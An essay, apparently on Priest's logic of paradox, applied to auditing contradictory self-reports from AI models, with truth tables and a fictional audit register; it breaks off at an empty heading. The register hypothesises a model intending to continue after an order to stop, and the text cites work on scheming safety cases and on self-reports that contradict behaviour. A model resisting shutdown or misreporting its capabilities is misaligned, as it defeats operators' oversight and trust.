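# Priest's logic of paradox and contradictory self-reports from AI systems

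## Why contradictory self-reports are a problem for those who rely on them

People who deploy AI models often ask the models about themselves, and the answers do not always agree. Suppose a company runs a model to edit documents in one folder. When two users ask whether it can read files outside that folder, it answers yes to one and no to the other. In classical logic, the standard system in textbooks and most reasoning software, those two answers together entail every statement, including statements that have nothing to do with files. In 1979 the philosopher Graham Priest published the logic of paradox, or LP, which allows a statement to be both true and false without every other statement following from it.

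Priest developed LP for puzzles such as the liar paradox ("This sentence is not true") and seems never to have applied it to what AI models report about themselves, so any such application is a reconstruction. Its usefulness depends on what goes wrong when a model contradicts itself, and for whom.

### Real and apparent contradictions

A self-report is a statement that an AI model makes about itself, here mainly about what it can do or what it intends. It need not come from introspection. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) counts a self-report as accurate when it agrees with the model's observed behaviour, whether the model drew on its internal states, on cues in the prompt or on general knowledge about language models. A contradiction is a statement together with its negation, in the same sense and about the same time and circumstances. Many pairs of answers that look contradictory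 in a log are not, because they concern different times or circumstances.

Time and circumstances are the easiest to check. An administrator may have widened the model's permissions between the two conversations, or the first user's session may have included a file-search tool that the second user's lacked. A deployed model's abilities depend on its tools and permissions, so the statement "the model can read files outside its folder" is incomplete unless it specifies the deployment and the time.

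Ambiguity is harder to deal with. "Can" may mean that the operating system would let the model open the file, or that the company's rules permit it to, and the model could truthfully affirm one and deny the other. Philosophers call resolving a contradiction this way parameterisation. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) is that elephants are big among land animals and not big among planets. The entry cautions that being able to split a meaning in two does not make the split correct, and that each case needs its own justification. An auditor who resolves every conflict by finding a second sense of "can" will never find a contradiction. If "can" changes meaning between two answers, an argument that relies on both may also equivocate, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists equivocation among the fallacies that can invalidate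 a safety argument.

Some sentences sound contradictory but are consistent. "I can read those files, but I don't believe that I can" is an instance of Moore's paradox, in which both halves may be true but nobody can sensibly assert them together. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on such sentences, built from 200 propositions. The models mostly ranked them between coherent sentences and outright contradictions, as people do. When the researchers changed the story so that the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance of the same words rose by an average of 53 percentage points if the models reasoned before answering and 40 if they did not. Auditors also need to distinguish asserting from reciting. A model that writes lines for a fictional robot has not reported anything about itself. Similarly, if a model declines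 to say whether it can read the files, that is not a denial that it can.

A model's self-reports can also conflict with its behaviour. A model that says it cannot read outside files and then promptly reads one has made a single false report. Such mismatches seem to be common. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with human ratings. Among nine models that it profiled in detail, the two were unrelated or inversely related on every trait except verbosity. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but the raters found it the most guarded of the nine. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own conduct in nine behavioural evaluations. The models' predictions were just as good when the question was about "capable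 AI agents in general". So a model can describe itself consistently and still be a poor source. If an auditor logs the observed file access beside the denial, the log contains a contradiction, but the auditor can resolve it by believing the observation. An auditor with two conflicting reports and nothing better to decide between them is in a worse position.

Some real contradictions remain after this sifting. In August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended the account of xAI's chatbot, Grok. According to NDTV's *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, was briefly suspended from X*, the restored account posted that it "was never suspended" and that a screenshot of the notice was fake, while another of its posts said it had been suspended for breaching X's hostile conduct policy. Both posts concern the same event, and no second sense of "suspended" seems to reconcile them. AFP's *Grok stirs confusion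 over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) also describes conflicting explanations from the chatbot and the lack of an official one. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) documents another model that characterises itself in three mutually inconsistent ways depending on how the question is framed.

### From one contradiction to everything

Write c for "the model can read files outside its folder" and h for "the server room is flooded". Explosion is the classical rule that a contradiction entails every statement, and two short inferences are enough to get from the model's answers to the flood:

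1. c. (The answer to the first user.)
2. Not c. (The answer to the second user.)
3. c or h. (From line 1, since an "or" statement holds whenever one of its parts holds.)
4. h. (From lines 3 and 2: one of the two holds, and it is not c.)

If h is replaced with "the server room is dry", the same lines prove that too, even though nobody supplied any information about the server room. The inference to line 4 is disjunctive syllogism, which people use whenever they conclude that the keys must be in the bag because they are not in the coat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the whole argument to William of Soissons, in the twelfth century, though it is now named after the logician C. I. Lewis.

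Explosion also follows directly from the classical definition of validity, with no intermediate steps. An inference is classically valid when no possible case makes the premises true and the conclusion untrue. No classical case makes c and "not c" true together, so none makes them both true and h untrue, and the inference to h is therefore valid. Someone who wants to stop explosion has to do more than reject one line of the proof. They can admit cases in which c and "not c" both hold, or they can require more of a valid inference than that it preserve truth, for instance that the conclusion be relevant to the premises. Priest chose the first option, and as a result disjunctive syllogism is invalid in LP.

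Working software shows the same behaviour. A logic solver typically proves a hypothesis by showing that the premises cannot all be true while the hypothesis is false. If the premises cannot all be true together, every hypothesis passes this test. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes an agent that encountered this problem while using the solver Z3 on a puzzle with twelve facts and twelve rules. The solver "proved" a hypothesis and then its negation, which led the agent to check the premises alone and find them inconsistent. In Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, any theorem that assumes a whole number is both below and above zero is provable, whatever it concludes about the number. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) presents a checker that flags such theorems as vacuous.

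### Where the danger lies

The model that gave the two contradictory answers will not go on to assert unrelated claims, such as that there is a flood. Explosion concerns what follows from a set of statements, but a language model generates text one piece at a time and does not work out everything that follows from its earlier outputs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers do not explicitly train such models to keep a globally coherent system of beliefs, and the models in that work showed little exact coherence.

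*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested how 16 open-weight models handle contradictory premises. Each model received a chain of five if-then rules, a starting fact and a premise that contradicted an intermediate link, and was asked whether the end of the chain was true, false or indeterminate. In classical logic, these premises entail both the end of the chain and its negation, but the study scored "indeterminate" as correct. The seven models with ordinary instruction tuning almost never chose it and usually answered "true", as if the contradicting premise were absent. The nine reasoning models chose it between 7.5% and 72.5% of the time. This is indirect evidence, since the question always concerned the chain itself and never an unrelated statement like h, and the prompt did not explain that "indeterminate" was the label for conflicting premises. The models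 were also small by current standards. Still, the models failed here by leaving the contradiction unremarked, which is close to the opposite of explosion.

People do not infer everything from a contradiction either. Harman (1984) argued that principles of logic are not principles for revising beliefs. Someone who believes p and "if p then q" need not infer q; if q is absurd, the sensible response is to give up one of the other two beliefs. Likewise, an auditor who reads a model's two contradictory answers will not infer an unrelated claim from them. Explosion therefore seems to pose no threat to a careful reader who has both answers at hand, but this is much less convincing for long written arguments and for programs.

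A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for some use. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, every step in the deductive part of such an argument must be logically valid, and evidence must support the claims at the bottom. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers checked the validity of every element of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. But if a safety case had contradictory self-reports among its premises, any conclusion would follow from them validly in classical logic, including both "the model is safe" and "the model is not safe". Reviewers could find the fault only by checking the premises, not the validity of the steps. They might still miss it, because the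 two claims might be far apart in the argument or conflict only in combination with several others, and no general algorithm finds every hidden inconsistency.

A contradiction between two self-reports also makes the other reports harder to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* reports the philosopher Peter Milne's account, on which to assert something is to offer it to others as evidence for their own inquiries. An inconsistent set of assertions, taken as a whole, cannot serve as evidence. An auditor with a thousand logged answers, two of which contradict each other, therefore needs a principled way to keep using the other 998.

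Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells an automated policy engine. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that language models translate a chatbot's answer into logical formulas, which a solver tests against if-then rules that the customer has approved. The engineers evidently anticipated explosion, because input such as "I'm full-time and also part-time" gets a separate result, IMPOSSIBLE. So does a policy under which all employees get vacation days and no employees do, an example from AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. When the engine returns this result, it draws no conclusion about the claims. This is a sound design for a single answer about parental leave. It would work poorly for a standing collection of a model's self-reports, because a contradiction about file access would also block an urgent and undisputed warning in the same collection. *Sound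 and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a reasoner that takes its facts from a language model and uses a logic without explosion.

### Paraconsistency and dialetheism

A paraconsistent logic is one in which explosion fails, so that some conclusions follow from a contradiction but not all. Dialetheism is the much bolder thesis that some contradictions are true. Dialetheists need a paraconsistent logic, since otherwise their true contradictions would make every statement true, a position called trivialism, which almost no one holds. But someone can reject explosion without accepting dialetheism, for instance merely because databases contain mistakes, and most people who work on paraconsistent logics hold a modest view of this kind.

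Someone can use LP, which includes the value "both true and false", without being a dialetheist like Priest. An auditor who refuses to infer a flood from two contradictory answers about files rejects explosion in that setting, without taking a position on whether file permissions can be contradictory. Even this modest use of a special logic may not be needed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* remarks that a student who makes an arithmetic error needs more tutorials in arithmetic, not a special logic. If a model's contradictory answers are errors of that kind, the right response may be to test the model's file access and delete the wrong answer. This is reasonable when a quick test is available, but it helps less when the question is what a model intends, or when someone has to make a decision before the test can be run.

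### A register with a contradiction in it

A register is the collection of self-reports and rules from which an auditor or a program draws conclusions. The small example below is fictional, and no real model gave these answers.

| Entry | In words | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| c | The model can read files outside its folder. | Answer to the first user |
| not c | The model cannot read files outside its folder. | Answer to the second user |
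| not c or r | If the model can read files outside its folder, its access needs review. | Auditor's rule |
| i | The model means to continue after an order to stop. | A further answer, which no other answer denies |
| not i or a | If the model means to continue after an order to stop, someone must alert an operator. | Auditor's rule |

Here r stands for "the model's access needs review" and a for "someone must alert an operator". Both rules use the material conditional, in which "if A then B" means "not A, or B". Nothing in the register concerns the flooded server room, h.

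In classical logic, these five entries entail r, a and h, and also the negation of each. An auditor would want a to follow, since the answer about stopping is undisputed and the stakes are high, but not h. It is less clear whether r should follow, because the model both reported and denied having the access that calls for a review.

There are four competing views of the first two entries. On Priest's dialetheism, it is at least conceivable that c is both true and false, in which case both answers are correct and both stay. A more cautious view keeps both entries but treats them only as recorded information, just as a customer database may hold two birth dates for one person without anyone believing that both are correct. A third view is that the two answers may belong to separate contexts, each consistent by itself, and that the mistake lies in combining them. The fourth, where most engineers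 would probably start, is that one of the answers is wrong and must be removed.

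## How Priest's logic of paradox works

An auditor who leaves both answers about file access in the register needs rules for what follows from them. LP supplies these rules by adding only one truth value to the classical two and treating sentences with that value as acceptable premises or conclusions.

### Origins

The Argentine logician Florencio Asenjo devised the core of the system before Priest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the approach to Asenjo's 1954 doctoral dissertation. He published it in 1966 as "a calculus of antinomies", an antinomy being a statement that appears to be both true and false. Priest's *The logic of paradox* (1979) cited Asenjo's paper and gave the logic its present name. In *Glutty theories and the logic of antinomies*, Beall, Hughes and Vandegrift (2013) credit Asenjo with the propositional part, which covers "and", "or" and "not", and Priest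 with extending it to statements about all or some things.

In *Paraconsistency and its Possibilities*, Priest (2026) names the paradoxes of self-reference as the main initial motive for the view behind his 1979 paper. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", states that it is not true, so if it is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is true. Classifying such sentences as neither true nor false helps only until someone produces the sentence "This sentence is either false or neither true nor false", as Hazen and Pelletier (2017) point out in *K3, Ł3, LP, RM3, A3, FDE, M*. If that sentence is neither, it is true after all. If such sentences are instead classified as both true and false, the matching sentence, "This sentence is either false or both true and false", turns out to be both, which this approach allows.

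### Three values

In LP, an interpretation assigns each simple statement one of three values: 1 for true only, 0 for false only, and 0.5 for both true and false. A statement with the value 0.5 is a glut. Writing v(A) for the value of A, the values of compound statements are:

- v(not A) = 1 − v(A)
- v(A and B) = the smaller of v(A) and v(B)
- v(A or B) = the larger of v(A) and v(B)

Since "if A then B" is only "not A, or B", it needs no rule of its own. These rules produce the following table.

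| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The four rows without a 0.5 under A or B make up the classical truth table. The value 0.5 is not a probability. If an auditor gave a probability of 0.5 to c, the claim that the model can read outside files, the probability of "c and not c" would still be zero, whereas LP gives "c and not c" the value 0.5 when c has the value 0.5.

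In LP, a compound can contain a glut without being a glut itself. For example, "c or i" has the value 1 whenever i does, whatever the value of c. In the three-valued logic that the Swedish logician Sören Halldén published in 1949, any compound with a middle-valued part also takes the middle value, which Priest calls "infectious".

A statement counts as holding in LP when its value is 1 or 0.5, the designated values. An inference is valid when no interpretation gives all the premises designated values and the conclusion the value 0. Any interpretation that does this is a countermodel and shows that the inference is invalid. A logical truth is a statement with a designated value in every interpretation.

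Explosion has a short countermodel. Let c be 0.5 and h, the statement about the flooded server room, be 0. Then "not c" is 1 − 0.5, which is also 0.5, so c and "not c" both hold and h does not. The same values show where the four-line proof of the flood fails. Line 3, "c or h", has the value 0.5, so it holds. Line 4, h, has the value 0, so the faulty step is the disjunctive syllogism. People find that step compelling because they assume that if "not c" is true, c cannot be, and so h must be the true half of "c or h". Priest (2008) replies in *An Introduction to Non-Classical Logic* that this assumption fails once gluts are possible, because c and "not c" may then both be true.

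### The same logic without numbers

The numbers are a convenience. LP has an equivalent version with only the two familiar truth values, in which a statement may relate to true, to false, or to both, and must relate to at least one of them. The conditions for compound statements are then:

- "Not A" is true exactly when A is false, and false exactly when A is true.
- "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are true, and false exactly when at least one part is false.
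- "A or B" is true exactly when at least one part is true, and false exactly when both parts are false.

A classical logician would accept every one of these conditions but would add the assumption that no statement is both true and false. Suppose c is both true and false, and h is false only. Then "c or h" is true because c is true, and also false because c and h are both false, so it is a glut, as the table shows. The conjunction "c and h" is false only, because h is false only, so its value is 0.

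LP distinguishes "false" from "not true", which classical logic treats as equivalent. When the auditor enters "not c" in the register, the entry records that c is false but allows that c is also true. A longer entry could not exclude this either. If every simple statement has the value 0.5, so does every compound, so any set of entries can all be true while c is a glut. A solver that looks for premises that cannot all be true would therefore never find any in LP.

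LP requires every statement to be at least true or false, so it has no value for "no information". The register contains nothing about the server room, but each interpretation still makes h true, false or both. Dropping the requirement yields a four-valued logic, first degree entailment (FDE), in which a statement can also be neither true nor false.

To handle statements about "all" or "some", LP gives each predicate two collections: the things it is true of and the things it is false of. Together they must cover everything under discussion, and they may overlap. Suppose there are three files outside the folder, and "readable by the model" is true and not false of the first and third, but both true and false of the second. The statements that each file is readable then have the values 1, 0.5 and 1. "Every file is readable" takes the smallest of these, 0.5, so a contradictory report about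 one file makes the general claim a glut, provided that no file has the value 0. "Some file is readable" takes the largest, 1.

LP allows any predicate to produce a glut. As Beall and colleagues describe it, a logic that Asenjo and J. Tamburino published in 1975 instead divides predicates into those that can never produce a glut and those that must produce at least one. Explosion still holds for contradictions involving the first sort. An auditor using this system could declare in advance that "flooded" is a consistent predicate and "readable" is not.

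### Kleene's logic

The American logician Stephen Kleene had already used the same tables for "and", "or" and "not", with the middle value meaning neither true nor false. According to Hazen and Pelletier, one way to make sense of his tables is to take the middle value to mean that a statement is true or false but nobody knows which. The one formal difference from LP is that Kleene's logic designates only the value 1.

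In Kleene's logic, "c or not c" is not a logical truth, because it has the undesignated value 0.5 when c does. The logic has no logical truths at all, since any statement has the value 0.5 when all its simple parts do. Unlike in LP, modus ponens, the inference from A and "if A then B" to B, is valid. Explosion is also valid because, as in classical logic, c and "not c" can never both have the value 1.

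So if an auditor marks c "unknown" but keeps both conflicting answers in the register as premises, Kleene's logic does not help, because the flood still follows from them. To avoid that conclusion, the auditor has to withdraw both answers, since a statement with the value "unknown" does not hold. LP is designed to let the auditor keep both.

### Inferences that survive

LP and classical logic have exactly the same logical truths in the language of "and", "or" and "not". In LP's truth table, changing the value of one part of a compound from 1 or 0 to 0.5 either leaves the compound's value unchanged or makes it 0.5. It follows that every classical tautology (a statement that is true in every row of its classical truth table) is also a logical truth of LP. If we replace each 0.5 among the simple statements in an LP interpretation with 1, the interpretation becomes classical, so the tautology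 has the value 1. When we restore the 0.5s, its value either stays 1 or becomes 0.5, and both values are designated. Conversely, every classical interpretation is also an LP interpretation, so LP cannot have any logical truths that classical logic lacks.

The law of non-contradiction, "not both A and not A", remains a logical truth in LP. If c is 0.5, then "c and not c" is 0.5 and so is its negation, so both are designated. A register in LP can therefore contain a contradiction and still support the law that forbids contradictions, though the law's instance for c is then itself a glut.

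Many everyday inferences also remain valid:

- From A and B separately, infer "A and B".
- From "A and B", infer A.
- From A, infer "A or B".
- From "not not A", infer A, and the reverse.
- From "not both A and B", infer "not A or not B", and the reverse.
- From "neither A nor B", infer "not A and not B", and the reverse.
- From "if A then B", infer "if not B then not A".

The fifth and sixth are De Morgan's laws. The first allows an auditor to combine the two answers, given to different users on different occasions, into the single statement "the model can read files outside its folder and it cannot". Some other paraconsistent logics do not allow this step.

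### Inferences that fail

Most inferences that fail in LP combine statements to reach a conclusion more definite than any of them. Each row of the next table gives values that make every premise 0.5 and the conclusion 0.

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion | Countermodel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive syllogism | A or B; not A | B | A = 0.5, B = 0 |
| Modus ponens | A; if A then B | B | A = 0.5, B = 0 |
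| Modus tollens | if A then B; not B | not A | A = 1, B = 0.5 |
| Reductio | if A then B; if A then not B | not A | A = 1, B = 0.5 |
| Chaining | if A then B; if B then C | if A then C | A = 1, B = 0.5, C = 0 |

Modus ponens fails for the same reason as disjunctive syllogism. Here "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so the two inferences differ only in where the negation appears.

An auditor would use modus tollens to infer a limit on the model's abilities. Suppose that if the model can read outside files, it can read the payroll file, and that the model reports that it cannot read the payroll file. In classical logic, it follows that the model cannot read outside files. This does not follow in LP, because the statement that the model can read the payroll file may be a glut, both true and false. The if-then premise is then true even if the model has full access to outside files.

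Reductio refutes an assumption by deriving a contradiction from it. If a register already contained both c and "not c", an auditor could use this rule to refute any assumption, even one unrelated to c. LP rejects the rule in this general form. Suppose A is true and not false, and c is a glut. The contradiction then holds, but it does not come from A, and "not A" is not true. LP does keep a narrower form: if A entails a contradiction without help from other premises, "not A" is a logical truth, as in classical logic.

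LP keeps all the classical tautologies even though modus ponens fails. As Hazen and Pelletier note, "if A, and if A then B, then B" is a logical truth of LP, yet B cannot be inferred from A and "if A then B". Similarly, "if c and not c, then the server room is flooded" is a logical truth of LP, but it does no harm because nobody can use it to infer that the server room is flooded. *Generating proof systems for three-valued propositional logics* (2024) reports that adding modus ponens to LP brings back classical logic. This is because every classically valid inference from finitely many premises corresponds to a tautology of the form "if the premises, then the conclusion". LP already has all of those tautologies, so modus ponens would let the auditor infer each conclusion from its premises, including the flood from "c and not c".

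Beall and colleagues report that no conditional definable in LP obeys modus ponens, so the auditor cannot solve the problem by defining a new "if" in LP's own vocabulary. Any reasonable conditional should hold when both its parts are false only, since "if A then A" ought to hold whatever A is. If the value of A then changes from 0 to 0.5 while B stays at 0, the conditional stays designated, because of the same property of the table that preserved the tautologies. A is now designated too, but B is not. This gives a countermodel to modus ponens for every such conditional built from "and", "or" and "not".

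LP's weakness has drawn criticism for decades. The logician Solomon Feferman, whom Hazen and Pelletier quote, concluded in 1984 that "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning" was possible in either LP or Kleene's logic. This is a fair criticism of LP on its own, although Priest and others have proposed additions to the system. Every failure in the table involves at least one statement that is a glut. When every statement is true only or false only, LP gives the same results as classical logic. But a valid inference must work in every interpretation, and LP's interpretations always include some with gluts.

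### The register in LP

For the five entries of the register, let c and i have the value 0.5, and let r, a and h have the value 0.

| Entry | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | assigned | 0.5 |
| not c | 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| not c or r | larger of 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 |
| i | assigned | 0.5 |
| not i or a | larger of 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 |

Every entry is designated, but r, a and h are not, so none of the three follows from the register. Their negations do not follow either, because if c is 0.5 and the other four statements are 1, every entry is again designated, while "not r", "not a" and "not h" are all 0. In classical logic, the register entails r, a, h and their negations.

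This is the result the auditor wanted for h. It is at least defensible for r, the claim that the model's access needs review, because the second user's answer, "not c", satisfies the auditor's rule, "not c or r", whether or not r is true. An auditor might still want a review because the answers conflict, but that would require a rule about conflicting answers rather than access.

Being unable to infer a, the alert to an operator, is much harder to accept, because no other answer denies i. The rule is "not i or a", and the interpretation above satisfies it by making i a glut, so both i and "not i" hold. Nothing in the register suggests that i is a glut, but nothing rules it out, and one such interpretation makes the inference from i and the rule to a invalid.

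The contradiction about file access does not cause this failure. If the auditor deletes both answers about c and the rule about review, the remaining two entries still have the same countermodel, with i at 0.5 and a at 0. An auditor who adopted LP as a precaution would lose this alert, and every other alert that depends on modus ponens, before any AI model had contradicted itself.

The whole register can be checked with a mechanical test Priest describes, which lists every combination of values. Five simple statements with three values each make 243 interpretations. Each further statement triples the number, so the method soon becomes impractical. Every entry is designated in 45 of the 243, and c is 0.5 in all 45 because no other value makes both answers hold. The value of a is 0 in only nine of the 45, and i is 0.5 in each of those nine. Where i is true only, the rule ensures that a holds.

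LP therefore supports a weaker conclusion about the alert than the auditor needs. The register entails "a, or both i and not i", which means that either someone must alert an operator or the model both means and does not mean to continue after an order to stop. Ruling out the second alternative would establish the first, but the auditor can't do this by adding the entry "not both i and not i". That statement is already a logical truth of LP and holds even when i is a glut, so adding it changes nothing.

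## The view that a contradictory self-report can be true

LP shows what follows if c, the statement that the model can read files outside its folder, is both true and false. It gives no reason to believe that c or any other statement really is both. Priest argues separately that some statements are, and if he is right, an auditor who gets two conflicting answers from the model has to consider that both may be true.

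### How much dialetheism claims

The philosophers JC Beall and Greg Restall distinguish four grades of paraconsistent commitment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Each row of the table gives a stronger view than the one above it.

| Grade | Claim | Applied to the register |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle-strength | A contradiction does not entail every statement. | The flood does not follow from c and "not c". |
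| Full-strength | Some inconsistent theories that do not entail everything are interesting or important. | The register is worth reasoning from as it stands. |
| Industrial-strength | Some of these theories could be true. | Perhaps no model both can and cannot read such files, but one could. |
| Dialetheic | Some of these theories are true. | Some contradictions are true, and this may be one of them. |

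The last row is a claim about how things are, so someone who makes it has to produce a true contradiction.

### Priest's candidates

*In Contradiction* (Priest 2006) begins with the liar paradox. Priest's main premise is the T-scheme, the principle that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it says. For example, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. By the T-scheme, the liar sentence is true if and only if it is not true. Since it must be either true or not true, Priest concludes that it is both.

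Philosophers have tried to block this argument by restricting the T-scheme, or by arranging languages in a hierarchy so that none can describe the truth of its own sentences. Priest objects that English plainly can describe the truth of English sentences, and that new versions of the paradox keep arising for the consistent theories. In his chapter in *The Law of Non-Contradiction* (Priest, Beall and Armour-Garb, 2004), he argues that consistent theories are complicated and full of ad hoc devices, whereas his own theory of truth is little more than the T-scheme. He counts consistency as one virtue among several and thinks the others outweigh it here. He says his theory would lose this advantage if it came to need as many repairs as its rivals.

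Dialetheists, who hold that some contradictions are true, need a separate solution for at least one paradox. Curry's paradox comes from the sentence "If this sentence is true, then everything is true". A dialetheist can't call this sentence both true and false, because if it is true at all, everything is. The usual solution is to weaken the rules for "if", which doesn't involve treating any sentence as both true and false. The case for true contradictions from the liar paradox is still serious, but it depends on a judgement about which theory of truth has the fewest defects overall.

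Priest's next candidates are words with more than one criterion of application. Scientists can determine temperature with mercury or electrochemical thermometers, among other methods, and so far these have agreed wherever both work. Suppose they one day diverge for some unknown reason, although both are working correctly. By one criterion an object is between 200 and 210 degrees, and by the other it is between 210 and 220, and so not between 200 and 210. Priest chose this example because the temperature ranges are not vague. "Left wing" and "right wing" are vaguer but work similarly. A party with an unusual mixture of principles may satisfy enough of the conditions for each, although being right wing rules out being left wing.

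The thermometer example works only if each reading is part of what it is to have that temperature. If the readings are merely evidence of temperature, the natural conclusion is that at least one is misleading.

Borderline cases of vague words may also produce gluts. An adolescent seems to be neither clearly an adult nor clearly not one, and some logicians, including Priest in later work, have proposed that such a person both is and is not an adult. *In Contradiction* mentions vagueness only in passing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this proposal would put contradictions more or less everywhere, since vague words are everywhere. That fits badly with Priest's argument, discussed below, that true contradictions are rare. Beall, who accepts gluts for the liar, argues against them for vagueness.

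Inconsistent laws make a better case. Priest imagines a country whose constitution gives the vote to all property holders and denies it to all women. Women could not own property when it was written, so the clauses did not conflict. After the property law changes, a woman named Jan who owns property arrives at a polling station. One clause gives her the right to vote and the other denies it.

Courts sometimes read unstated exceptions into laws, for instance because a later law overrides an earlier one or a statute overrides custom, and Priest accepts this where there are grounds for it. But the two clauses may have the same rank and date, and nobody may know what the drafters intended. He calls it "mere whimsy" to insist on an unstated exception even then. A judge will settle Jan's case by changing the law, but the earlier law remains inconsistent. If every law lapsed when it conflicted with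 another, nobody could be sure what the law was, because no general procedure detects inconsistency.

This argument is more persuasive than the one about thermometers because legislatures create rights by enactment. If one properly enacted clause is enough for Jan to have the right, and another is enough for her to lack it, no further fact could make either clause wrong.

### Evidence for a contradiction

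Priest holds that people ought to accept whatever they have good evidence for, including contradictions. He gives the example of an author who has checked every claim in a book and so has good reason to believe each one. The author also knows that factual books always contain errors, and so has good reason to believe that at least one of the claims is false. These beliefs are inconsistent, but it is hard to call the author irrational.

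This does not make every contradiction acceptable. People often ask Priest for a criterion that separates true contradictions from the rest, and he answers that nobody has a criterion for separating truths from falsehoods in general. We have to judge each contradiction on its merits, like any other claim. So if a model fails a safety test, its developer cannot escape criticism by accepting that the model is both safe and not safe. In the collection by Priest and colleagues, he gives the example of people who believe that the earth is flat. They can keep their beliefs consistent by inventing a new excuse for every observation, but they are still irrational.

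Priest also thinks we should start out sceptical of any claim that a contradiction is true. People constantly use disjunctive syllogism, which can fail only when a statement is a glut, and it seldom misleads them. True contradictions must therefore be rare, and Priest concludes that they "should not be multiplied beyond necessity". When a well-supported theory leads to a contradiction, he recommends comparing the hypothesis that the contradiction is true with the hypothesis that there is a mistake somewhere. He compares this to the situation of a card player who believes the dealer is honest and then sees the dealer receive a perfect hand at a crucial moment. Either the dealer cheated or something very improbable happened by chance.

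Similarly, two conflicting answers prove little to an auditor, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a model answers questions about its file access correctly 90% of the time when only one answer is correct, that it would say yes half the time if c were a glut, and that its answers are independent. If c is true only or false only, the probability of a yes followed by a no is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If c is a glut, it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The conflict therefore favours a glut by a factor of almost three. But if the auditor initially gave a glut a probability of 1%, that probability is still below 3% after the two answers. If the model were only 60% accurate, the conflict would have a probability of 0.24 without a glut, almost the same as with one, so it would provide almost no evidence for a glut.

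In Priest's own version of probability theory, the probabilities of c and "not c" add up to 1 plus the probability that both hold. An auditor who gives each answer a probability of 0.9 must therefore give the contradiction a probability of 0.8, and two logged answers are far too little evidence for that.

A more basic difference from Priest's thermometer readings is that a model's answers about its file access are not part of having that access, so the two answers can only be evidence about c. An argument that c is a glut would have to rest on whatever makes c true or false, such as the model's performance or the company's rules.

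### Three self-reports

#### A report about its own truth

If a model's entire output is "What I am now saying about myself is not true", it has produced the liar sentence in the first person, and Priest's argument applies unchanged. A similar paradox can arise across two conversations. If the model tells one user "My answer to the second user is true" and tells the second "My answer to the first user is false", neither answer is paradoxical alone, but together they form a loop in which supposing either answer false implies that it is true.

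Someone could try to remove the contradiction by splitting the word "true" into levels, so that the sentence is untrue at one level and true at the next. Priest demands independent grounds for such a split, and these are hard to find here. He remarks that "This sentence is false" is hardly ambiguous in the way that "He was hit by a bat" is. A speaker can also bring the paradox back by saying "not true at any level".

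So this self-report is the best candidate for a true contradiction, but it is almost useless to an auditor because it conveys nothing about what the model can do or intends. The argument would be the same if a person had written the sentence.

#### A report about a capability

Suppose the model has opened an outside file once in fifty attempts, although the company's rules forbid this. The model can read outside files if "can" means "has succeeded at least once", but not if it means "succeeds reliably" or "is permitted to".

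Here a split between senses has the independent justification that Priest would require. A single log entry shows that the model has succeeded once, but it takes a series of trials to show reliability and a policy document to show permission. The three facts also matter for different purposes. One success may be enough to alarm a security team, whereas a customer who wants the files read needs reliability. Engineers would distinguish these senses even if there were no contradiction to avoid, and once they do, c and "not c" no longer conflict.

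The split is harder to defend when an official rule combines the criteria. A policy might classify a model as "capable" if it has succeeded at least once in testing and as "not capable" if it succeeds in fewer than one attempt in ten. Under this policy, a model with one success in fifty attempts is both capable and not capable. Replacing "capable" with two new words would be sensible, but it would change the policy, just as the judge in Jan's case changes the law.

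Permissions can conflict in the same way. Suppose one rule permits the finance team's assistant to read every finance file and another forbids it to read payroll files. The rules are consistent until someone stores a payroll file among the finance files. Beall and colleagues give a similar example, in which all citizens have the right to vote and no felons do, so a contradiction arises only if a citizen commits a felony.

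In Priest's system, "permitted" means "not forbidden", so an assistant that is both permitted and forbidden to read a file is in a contradictory position. To report accurately whether it may read the file, it would have to answer both yes and no. By contrast, Priest points out that being obliged to do something and also obliged not to do it is unpleasant but not contradictory, since neither obligation is the negation of the other.

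This is probably the best case for a contradictory self-report that is correct on both sides and matters in practice, but it is a narrow one. Access-control systems often have a tie-breaking rule, for example that prohibitions override permissions, and such a rule provides the grounds for an exception that were missing in Jan's case. Without such a rule, the company would learn from the two answers that its rules need correcting, and an administrator could correct them.

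#### A report about an intention

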